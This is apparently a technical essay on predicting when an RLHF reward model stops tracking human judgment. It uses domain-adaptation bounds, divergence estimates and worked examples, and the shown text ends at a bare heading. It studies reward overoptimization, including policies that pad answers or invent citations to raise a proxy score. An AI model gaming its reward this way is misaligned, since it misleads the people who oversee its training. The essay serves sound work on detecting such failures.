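# Predicting when a reward model fails from the distance between its labeled data and the policy's outputs

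## The problem: a reward model scores outputs it was not trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good prose. People compare pairs of the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any output. Training then pushes the language model, called the policy, toward outputs that score well.

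The policy keeps changing during training while the human comparisons used to train the reward model stay fixed, so after enough training the policy writes text unlike anything the annotators saw. The reward model still scores this text, and the scores can keep rising while people like the outputs less, which researchers call overoptimization. Developers have both the text people judged and the text the policy now writes, so they could measure the distance between them. Whether that distance can predict when the scores stop tracking human judgment depends on what goes wrong.

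### From comparisons to scores to a new policy

Developers usually start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy. It writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes annotators marking a five- or eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers then usually reduce the mark to a choice between the two. The label records only which response the annotator preferred, even if both are wrong.

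The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns these choices into numbers. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means a coin flip, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that reads a single number off its final internal state, and adjust the weights to minimize the average of

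$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all comparisons. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 points costs 0.13; a pair in which it trails by 2 costs 2.13. This loss contains only labeled pairs, so the scores of all other text rest on whatever the network happens to generalize. It also contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged, which means the scores have no natural zero.

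Next comes optimization. The policy writes responses to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

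where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the KL divergence of whole responses is a much bigger number than an average per token.

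Total variation is a cruder measure, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that every response is either short or long, and that the reference policy writes long ones 50% of the time and the policy 60% of the time. Total variation is 0.1, and the KL divergence is $0.6\log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4\log(0.4/0.5) \approx 0.02$ nats. If the reference policy instead writes long responses 0.1% of the time and the policy 10.1%, total variation is still 0.1, but the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, about 18 times larger. KL divergence rises steeply when the policy favors outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. If the reference policy wrote the labeled responses, annotators will have seen very few such outputs.

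Developers can also optimize without training anything by using best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence, as Lambert notes, but selection alone still shifts the distribution substantially. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time and the reward model scores that kind above all others, best-of-n sampling selects it 15% of the time at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

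### Two distributions, and two ways for them to part

The labeled distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses on which annotators made their comparisons. The policy distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses that the current policy produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, write each as a product of a prompt part and a response part:

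$$P_{\text{labeled}}(x,y) = q(x)\,\mu(y\mid x), \qquad P_{\text{policy}}(x,y) = p(x)\,\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the labeled prompts, $p$ the distribution of the prompts that the policy now answers, and $\mu$ the policy that wrote the labeled responses, by default the reference policy.

The prompts and the responses can each shift independently. If a reward model was trained on summaries of forum posts and now scores answers to medical questions, the prompts have shifted before the policy takes its first training step. If the prompts stay the same and the policy learns to write answers three times as long, the responses have shifted.

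The KL penalty measures only the second kind. It compares the two policies prompt by prompt, so an unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero even on prompts that no annotator saw. It can also measure distance from the wrong policy, because the reference policy may not have produced the labeled responses. Tang and colleagues allow for this by letting the labeled responses come from a mixture of several earlier policies. Razin and colleagues point out that developers may use a public reward model instead of training one, in which case the labeled responses may have come from other systems. Lambert reports a working assumption in the field that comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the current family of models, though he concedes that the need for this "is not well documented".

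### When human judgment stays fixed, and when it moves

Covariate shift occurs when the frequency of the inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the answer is the probability that a person prefers the first. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) treated cases such as surveys whose sample differs from the population. It showed that when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the truth, the best correction for large samples is to weight each observation by the ratio of its density in the population to its density in the sample.

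If a reward model could match human judgment everywhere and had unlimited data covering every kind of response, the shift to new outputs would not harm its accuracy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) realistically assumes that the network generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, and proves that in this case adding more comparisons like those in the original training data does not correct the scores on new outputs.

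Covariate shift no longer describes the problem accurately when the judges change. Commercial comparison data arrives in weekly batches. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor spend the first weeks calibrating, so the early and late parts of one dataset can reflect different readings of the instructions. He also considers it an open question whether repetitive labeling changes annotators' preferences, and whether paid annotators follow the guidelines or their own values. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a learned reward that has gone stale from one that the policy exploits. For stale rewards, it cites work that models preferences as drifting over time. In that work, giving old comparisons exponentially less weight kept the regret bounded, while standard direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, got worse.

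The distance between two sets of text can't reflect a change in how people judge that text. If a laboratory rewrites its guidelines to penalize flattery, the prompts and responses don't change, so the measured distance is zero, but the reward model is now wrong about a large class of outputs. A forecast based on distance might predict only failures that occur when the text changes and human judgment stays the same.

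### Three things that "failure" can mean

One meaning of failure is a fall in pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as people do. Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a distribution over pairs, and they warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran into this problem in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where language models judged pairs of stories. At every size they tried, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The cause is uncertain, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and a learned evaluator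 produced the ratings. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

Failure can also mean a growing overestimation gap, which is the average proxy reward minus the average gold reward on the policy's outputs. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The gold reward is the score from the standard the reward model imitates, which is either people or, in most experiments, a larger model standing in for them. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the two rewards need a common scale before they can be compared. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) standardizes them, but argues that averages hide disagreement among the highest-scoring responses, which affect the policy more.

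Failure can also mean the point where gold reward peaks. This meaning is closest to a developer's interests because the peak marks the checkpoint worth keeping. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical prompts against a cheap language-model judge that scored answers by a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. They rely on the two scores moving apart and don't interpret the size of the gap, since a judge with a constant bias would also produce a gap.

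The three can happen at quite different times. Suppose one prompt has three kinds of response. Plain answers have proxy and gold reward 0, good answers have 1 on both, and padded answers have a proxy reward of 2 but a gold reward of only 0.5. The reference policy produces plain answers 80% of the time, good answers 19% and padded answers 1%. Optimization at pressure $t$ multiplies each response's probability by $t$ raised to the power of its proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. (The resulting policy is the exact optimum of the penalized objective above when $\lambda = 1/\ln t$.) Accuracy is measured on pairs of responses of different kinds, drawn from the policy.

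| Pressure t | Padded share | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.015 | 99% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.06 | 0.377 | 0.328 | 0.049 | 96% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.33 | 0.628 | 0.488 | 0.140 | 86% |
| 8 | 22% | 0.88 | 0.946 | 0.622 | 0.324 | 64% |
| 16 | 40% | 1.68 | 1.275 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 37% |
| 32 | 60% | 2.54 | 1.551 | 0.654 | 0.897 | 17% |

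An alarm set at a gap of 0.1 goes off at t = 4, and one set at 70% accuracy goes off at t = 8. Gold reward peaks later, at t = 16, and by then the reward model ranks the policy's outputs less accurately than chance. The policy still improves between t = 8 and t = 16 because it produces fewer plain answers, and even padded answers have higher gold reward than plain ones.

The three failures don't have to occur together. If the padded answers had a gold reward of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the gap would still widen with pressure, but the reward model would rank every pair correctly and gold reward would never fall. A claim that some distance "predicts failure" is therefore incomplete without specifying which failure is meant.

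### What a forecast has to do

The prediction has to work without new human labels, since anyone with fresh comparisons on the policy's outputs can measure the failure directly. Ackermann and colleagues call such comparisons "both costly and time-consuming"; Lambert's example of a small contract runs for six weeks and costs about half a million dollars. A stronger model can replace the annotators, but the one that Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only at intervals. The remaining inputs are the text of the labeled data and of the policy's outputs, the probabilities that the policies assign to that text, and the reward model's scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking some signals of this kind, including the distribution of scores and the disagreement among several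 verifiers.

A forecast also has to come before the failure, and there may be little time. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so anyone waiting for a large value would have acted too late. The figure is probably an average per token, because a KL divergence of 0.007 nats over whole responses would limit total variation to about 0.06, too little to explain a 17-point loss. With 84 test questions, some of the drop may also be noise.

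Finally, a forecast has to beat a rule that doesn't require measuring distance, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained with different variants of the reward, all peaked near step 200, and the medical run peaked near step 240. Someone who had watched one of these runs could have stopped the others at close to the right step. The rule should do worse when the learning rate, the model or the reward model changes, so a distance measure would have to outperform it in those cases.

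## Theory: bounds from H-divergence and discrepancy distance

Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies models trained on one distribution and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on one person's email and used to sort someone else's. The theory assumes labeled examples from the old distribution and only unlabeled ones from the new. A developer with a fixed set of comparisons and fresh text from the policy has the same kinds of data. The best-known result bounds the error on the new distribution by the sum of three terms: the error on the old distribution, a distance between the two distributions, and a quantity λ that nobody can measure without labels from the new distribution. Whether the distance can predict the error on the new distribution depends largely on λ.

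### A distance that depends on the models

Let $z$ be a prompt with two responses, and let $f(z)$ be 1 if people prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. The reward model acts as a classifier $h$ that outputs 1 when the first response gets the higher score. Its error is the probability that it misorders a pair:

$$\varepsilon_L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_L}|h(z)-f(z)|, \qquad \varepsilon_\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_\pi}|h(z)-f(z)|,$$

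where $D_L$ is the distribution of labeled pairs and $D_\pi$ the distribution of pairs that the policy produces, prompts included.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons against using total variation, an obvious choice of distance. Finite samples aren't enough to estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that don't affect the models in question. If the policy switched to British spelling, total variation could reach its maximum of 1 even if no reward model in use reacted to spelling.

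They use the H-divergence instead, which considers only the events that a given class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers can pick out:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D,D') = 2\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr_{D}[h(z)=1]-\Pr_{D'}[h(z)=1]\big|.$$

The H-divergence is 0 when every classifier in the class outputs 1 equally often on both distributions, and 2 when some classifier separates them perfectly. Some papers leave out the factor of 2. The value also depends on the class. A class of constant classifiers gives 0 for any two distributions, while the class of all classifiers gives twice the total variation distance.

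If $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of reward models itself, this distance turns out to be useless for comparisons. When the two responses come in random order, every reward model prefers the first one half the time, whatever the distribution, so the H-divergence is always 0. What can change is how often two reward models disagree with each other. The symmetric-difference version of the divergence measures exactly this:

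$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_L,D_\pi) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr_{D_L}[h(z)\neq h'(z)]-\Pr_{D_\pi}[h(z)\neq h'(z)]\big|.$$

### Why the bound holds

Let $h^*$ be the model in the class with the smallest total error on the two distributions, and let λ be that total:

$$\lambda = \varepsilon_L(h^*)+\varepsilon_\pi(h^*).$$

Write $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which two models disagree. If a reward model $h$ misorders a pair, then either $h^*$ misorders it too or the two models disagree about it. On the policy's pairs, therefore,

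$$\varepsilon_\pi(h) \le \varepsilon_\pi(h^*) + \varepsilon_\pi(h,h^*).$$

The divergence is twice the largest change in disagreement between any two models in the class, so the change for these two is at most half of it:

$$\varepsilon_\pi(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_L(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_L,D_\pi).$$

On labeled pairs, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which gives $\varepsilon_L(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_L(h)+\varepsilon_L(h^*)$. Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives

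$$\varepsilon_\pi(h) \le \varepsilon_L(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_L,D_\pi) + \lambda.$$

This inequality holds for every reward model in the class and for any policy, including one that has learned to exploit that reward model. It can be loose because the divergence takes the worst case over all pairs of models, while the developer has only one reward model. Tighter bounds fix that model in advance. The inequality also covers only pairwise accuracy and does not show where gold reward peaks.

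### λ: could one reward model fit both distributions?

The first term is the share of held-out labeled pairs that the reward model misorders. The divergence and λ are less familiar, so a small example may help.

Suppose people prefer whichever answer is closer to 300 words. The annotators compared answers of 50 to 250 words, so the longer one always won. The policy has since learned to write answers of 350 to 600 words, where people prefer the shorter one. People follow the same rule in both cases, so this is covariate shift. Now let the class contain two reward models, one that scores the longer answer higher and one that scores the shorter answer higher. They disagree about every pair in both distributions, so their disagreement rate doesn't change and the divergence is 0. The model that favors longer answers has no errors on the labeled data but misorders every pair from the policy. Each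 model has an error of 0 on one distribution and 1 on the other, so λ is 1. The bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the true error and comes entirely from λ.

If the class also includes a third reward model that prefers the answer closer to 300 words, λ falls to 0, because that model is right everywhere. But it agrees with the "longer" model on every labeled pair and disagrees with it on every pair from the policy, so the divergence rises from 0 to 2. The bound is now 0 + 1 + 0, which is still 1. A richer class can lower λ, but it can also raise the divergence by including models that agree on the labeled data and disagree elsewhere. Reward models built from large language models form a very rich class, so a small λ probably comes with a divergence close to its maximum.

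Computing λ requires the error of $h^*$ on the policy's pairs, and measuring that error requires human judgments of those pairs. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt the old classifier. Those labels would also make forecasting unnecessary, since about 400 new comparisons are enough to estimate the reward model's error on the policy's outputs to within 5 percentage points.

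In their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. They argued that one good classifier probably exists for all products, because reviewers use the same words to praise a book as a deep fryer. That is plausible for reviews, but harder to say for a policy under optimization. Confident phrasing may go with correct answers in the labeled data but stop doing so once the policy has learned to sound confident about everything. A reward model that cannot check the answers would then have no rule that works on both distributions.

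Disagreement among annotators also raises λ. The theory allows $f(z)$ to be a fraction, such as 0.75 when three quarters of people prefer the first response. If annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, even the best possible reward model has an error of 0.25 on each distribution, so λ is at least 0.5. The bound then exceeds the error rate of a coin flip even when the distance is zero. Defining $f$ as the majority preference removes this noise from λ, but the developer then needs several labels per pair to measure the source error.

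### Discrepancy distance and regression losses

Misordered pairs are only one kind of failure. The overestimation gap depends on the size of the scores, and a distance built from yes-or-no classifiers cannot capture it. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the disagreement rate with the average of any loss $\ell$ between two models:

$$\mathrm{disc}_\ell(D_L,D_\pi) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_L}\,\ell(h'(z),h(z)) - \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}\,\ell(h'(z),h(z))\big|.$$

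If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy distance is half the symmetric-difference divergence. If the loss is the absolute difference between two scores, the inputs can be single responses instead of pairs. The overestimation gap is at most the average absolute difference between proxy and gold reward, so an upper bound on that average also bounds the gap, provided that both rewards are on the same scale and the scores are bounded.

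Their bound uses two benchmark models, the best one on the labeled distribution, $h_L^*$, and the best one on the policy distribution, $h_\pi^*$. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for an average loss and $f$ for the true values,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(h,f) \le \mathcal{L}_\pi(h_\pi^*,f) + \mathcal{L}_L(h,h_L^*) + \mathrm{disc}_\ell(D_L,D_\pi) + \mathcal{L}_L(h_L^*,h_\pi^*).$$

The proof follows the same steps as before. On the policy's outputs, the loss of $h$ is at most its difference from $h_\pi^*$ plus the loss of $h_\pi^*$. Measuring that difference on the labeled data instead changes it by at most the discrepancy. On the labeled data, the difference between $h$ and $h_\pi^*$ is at most the difference between $h$ and $h_L^*$ plus the difference between $h_L^*$ and $h_\pi^*$, which are the two remaining terms.

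These steps require a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Squared error violates the inequality, since the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while those between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. The Bradley-Terry training loss is not symmetric. Developers can still train with either loss and apply the bound to the absolute error of the resulting model.

The bound of Mansour and colleagues handles noisy labels better than the bound with λ. Suppose again that annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, one model is best on both distributions, and the distance is 0. A trained reward model that disagrees with the best one on 5% of pairs has a true error of 0.275 on both distributions. The bound with λ is 0.275 + 0.5 = 0.775. The bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, which is lower because it counts the unavoidable noise only once.

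It does not remove the need for new labels, since nobody can identify $h_\pi^*$ or its error without them. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the field's bounds, and most of those that use a divergence contain a term of this sort. The exceptions rely on assumptions. One of them concerns kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training points. If the labeling rule is the same on both distributions and lies within the model class, training on the old data instead of the new changes the loss at any point by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of regularization. This bound can use the measurable distance without a λ term only because it assumes that one model in the class fits both distributions.

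### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate an H-divergence from unlabeled text. To apply their method here, a developer marks each input from the labeled data 0 and each input from the policy 1, mixes equal numbers of each, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the class misclassifies a fraction $e$ of them, the H-divergence between the samples is $2(1-2e)$. In practice nobody can find the best classifier for most classes, so developers train one by ordinary means and use its error on held-out inputs in the same formula, which gives the proxy A-distance. This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

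A discriminator that errs 10% of the time gives a proxy A-distance of 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If this value stands in for the divergence and the reward model misorders 30% of labeled pairs, the bound is 0.30 + 1.6/2 = 1.10 before adding λ. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

| Discriminator accuracy | Proxy A-distance | Bound with λ = 0 | Bound with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
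| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

Even with λ at 0, the bound guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only while the discriminator is right less than 60% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the limit is 55%. A discriminator would easily score well above both limits on a policy that merely writes longer answers or opens them all the same way.

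The figures in the table are also not strictly valid, because the proxy A-distance can be lower or higher than the divergence in the bound. When the discriminator comes from the same class as the models, as in the review experiments, an imperfectly trained one underestimates the H-divergence, which is itself no larger than the symmetric-difference divergence in the bound. A valid guarantee needs an estimate that errs on the high side, and Ben-David and colleagues note that computing one is intractable even for linear classifiers. The proxy can be too high if the discriminator can use features that make no difference to the reward models. In the example with two length-based reward models, a discriminator that counts words separates the samples perfectly and gives a proxy A-distance of 2, while the divergence in the bound is 0.

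Then there is sampling error. With $m'$ unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the full theorem adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The review classifiers were linear models over 1,600 words and word pairs, with a VC dimension of 1,601. At 5,000 reviews per product type and 95% confidence, the term is about 9.7. Getting it down to 0.05 would take some 420 million reviews from each. A neural reward model has a far more complex class than this. Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with a complexity measure that depends on the data, which can give sharper results.

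Ben-David and colleagues tested whether their bound had the right shape, since they did not expect its numerical values to be meaningful. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance from book and DVD reviews alone pushed the bound above one half. Still, classifiers trained on more distant product types had higher error on clothing. A distance can evidently rank cases usefully even when the bound is too loose to be informative, but this is an empirical regularity that does not follow from the theorem.

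### Why an upper bound is not a forecast

The example with plain, good and padded answers shows the difference. We let the class contain every possible ranking of the three, so that λ is 0, and we compute the divergence exactly instead of estimating it. The reward model ranks padded answers above good ones. People disagree with that ranking in the original version but agree with it in the variant, where padded answers have a gold reward of 1.5.

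| Pressure t | Half the divergence | Bound, people prefer good answers | True error | True error if people prefer padded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0 |

If people prefer good answers, the bound looks like a decent forecast, because it rises with the true error and stays fairly close to it. If people prefer padded answers, the policy follows the same path and the divergence has the same values, but the reward model never makes a mistake. A large divergence means that the reward model could be failing, and only human judgment of padded answers can settle whether it is. Only about 1% of the labeled comparisons pair a good answer with a padded one, so a developer with a few hundred labeled comparisons would have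 only a handful that bear on the question.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an even sharper contrast. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The labeled inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, and the right answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The best threshold is 0.85, with an error of 5%. The new inputs all lie above 0.95, so the classifier with this threshold gets every one of them wrong if the right answer there is still 1, and every one right if it has changed to 0. In both cases, half the divergence is 0.95 and λ is at most 0.1. A popular remedy is to weight the labeled data to resemble the new inputs. Here, that makes the classifier right on every new input if the answers stayed the same, but wrong on every one if they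 changed.

### The impossibility results

Ben-David and colleagues show in the same paper that every algorithm needs both a small divergence and a small λ, unless it has labels from the new distribution or some further assumption. This applies even to algorithms that use the new inputs during training, which the bound does not assume.

Their theorems concern learners that receive any number of labeled examples from the old distribution and any number of unlabeled ones from the new. Both theorems assume covariate shift. One also assumes an arbitrarily small λ, and the other an arbitrarily small divergence. In either case, for every learner there is a labeling rule under which the learner's error on the new distribution is at least one half with probability at least one half.

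The second case is more surprising because the model class, threshold classifiers, can barely distinguish the two distributions. Labeled and new inputs alternate along a line, so every interval contains nearly the same share of each. All the labeled inputs have the answer 0. The new inputs could all have the answer 0 or all have the answer 1, and both possibilities are consistent with covariate shift because no input appears in both sets. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its error rates on the new inputs under the two possibilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

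The same reasoning limits forecasts of the reward model's error. Anyone who has only the old comparisons and the policy's unlabeled text sees the same data under both possibilities, so they have to give the same forecast. If the true error is 0% under one and 100% under the other, that forecast will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

These are worst cases that allow arbitrary labeling rules, but people tend to judge similar texts similarly, which rules out most constructions of the odd-and-even kind. However, Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with very strong assumptions about how the distributions relate, and a small class that contains a perfect model for the target, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those samples can be unlabeled, though, and a policy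 can generate unlabeled text easily. Worst cases still deserve more attention here than when a spam filter is applied to another person's inbox, because optimization moves the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### Distances between learned features

Developers rarely compare raw text because it is easier to run both sets of responses through a neural network and compare its internal features. The reward model's final layer is a natural choice for these features. The bound still holds, but λ is then the error of the best model that sees only those features, and it can be much larger than it would be for the full text.

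Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with numbers on a line. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 for those above −0.5 and 0 for the rest. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 for those below 1.5 and 0 for the rest. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs gives a feature that spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is 0. But the right answer is now 1 above 0.5 for the source and 1 below 0.5 for the target. Any classifier that uses the feature is right about a given value on one distribution and wrong on the other, so its two errors always add up to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

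Something similar could happen to a reward model. Suppose that in the labeled pairs one answer cites real sources and the other cites none, and people prefer the one with citations. The policy then learns to invent citations, and in new pairs people prefer the answer without them. If the reward model's features record only whether an answer has citations, a discriminator using those features cannot distinguish the two sets of pairs, and no scoring layer on top of them can fit the preferences in both. A discriminator that uses the text and can check the citations would detect the change.

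Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and house numbers while making the features of two image collections indistinguishable. Accuracy on the target collection rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They attribute the decline to the collections containing different proportions of each digit, and prove that the combined error has a lower bound that grows with such differences. For comparisons in random order, this bound is 0 and therefore uninformative, because the first response wins half the time on both distributions. The example with the shifted intervals still applies to such comparisons, since its proportions are also equal.

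They propose another upper bound that replaces the unmeasurable λ with the average difference between the two labeling rules, which is 0 whenever human judgment stays fixed. This bound needs the class to contain the labeling rule itself, and under fixed judgment that already makes λ equal to 0. In the earlier example, the class contains only a "longer" and a "shorter" reward model, so it doesn't meet this condition. Judgment is fixed and both the source error and the divergence are 0, so the new bound would put the error on the policy's pairs at 0, but the actual error is 100%.

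*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise criticizes applying these bounds to learned features without accounting for the information those features discard. It also argues that matching the two densities is often wasteful, and proposes measuring how well the source covers the target instead. The difference matters when a policy narrows to a subset of the labeled responses. If one kind of answer made up a tenth of those responses and the policy now writes nothing else, total variation is 0.9 and a discriminator would easily detect the change, even though annotators have already judged many answers of that kind.

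## Theory: bounds from probability ratios and KL divergence

A policy that narrows to a tenth of the labeled responses makes each of those 10 times as likely. Such probability ratios give a bound on the overestimation gap that has no λ term. The bound requires a strong coverage assumption, that the labeled distribution gives some probability to everything the policy writes. It also becomes uninformative for policies far from the labeled data, because the ratios grow too large.

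### The coverage bound

Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the proxy reward minus the gold reward for one prompt and response, and let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of that pair under the policy distribution divided by its probability under the labeled distribution. The overestimation gap is the average of $\Delta$ over the policy's outputs. Weighting by $w$ turns it into an average over the labeled distribution:

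$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}[w\,\Delta].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\Delta]\big| \le \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}[w^2]}}_{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}[\Delta^2]}.$$

The gap is at most $C$ times the reward model's root mean square error on the labeled distribution. Tang and colleagues call $C$ the coverage coefficient. It equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the labeled distribution, so it is 1 when the two distributions are the same. For the policy that narrowed to a tenth of the labeled responses, $w$ is 10 on that tenth and 0 elsewhere, so $C = \sqrt{0.1\times 100} \approx 3.2$. If the root mean square error is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.32.

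The proof assumes that $C$ is finite and that the policy never produces anything with zero probability under the labeled distribution. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the second condition usually holds in theory. The error term is a bigger practical problem because it compares the reward model's scores with the gold scores, and Tang and colleagues concede that it usually can't be measured from pairwise labels.

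In the earlier example with plain, good and padded answers, the reward model overrates padded answers by 1.5. Padded answers make up 1% of the labeled responses, so the root mean square error over those responses is $\sqrt{0.01\times 1.5^2} = 0.15$.

| Pressure t | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
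| 8 | 2.48 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 4.15 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 6.04 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The bound is nearly exact at high optimization pressure. Cauchy-Schwarz is an equality when each response's error is proportional to $w$, and optimization moves toward that case by favoring overrated responses. If people like padded answers and give them a gold reward of 1.5, the error falls to 0.05 and the bound at t = 16 falls to 0.21, against a true gap of 0.20. The divergence in the classifier bounds was the same in both versions of the example. This bound differs between them, but only because it uses the gold scores of the few padded answers in the labeled data. It rises smoothly through t = 16, where gold reward peaks, so it can't be used to locate the peak.

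### Splitting the coefficient into prompts and responses

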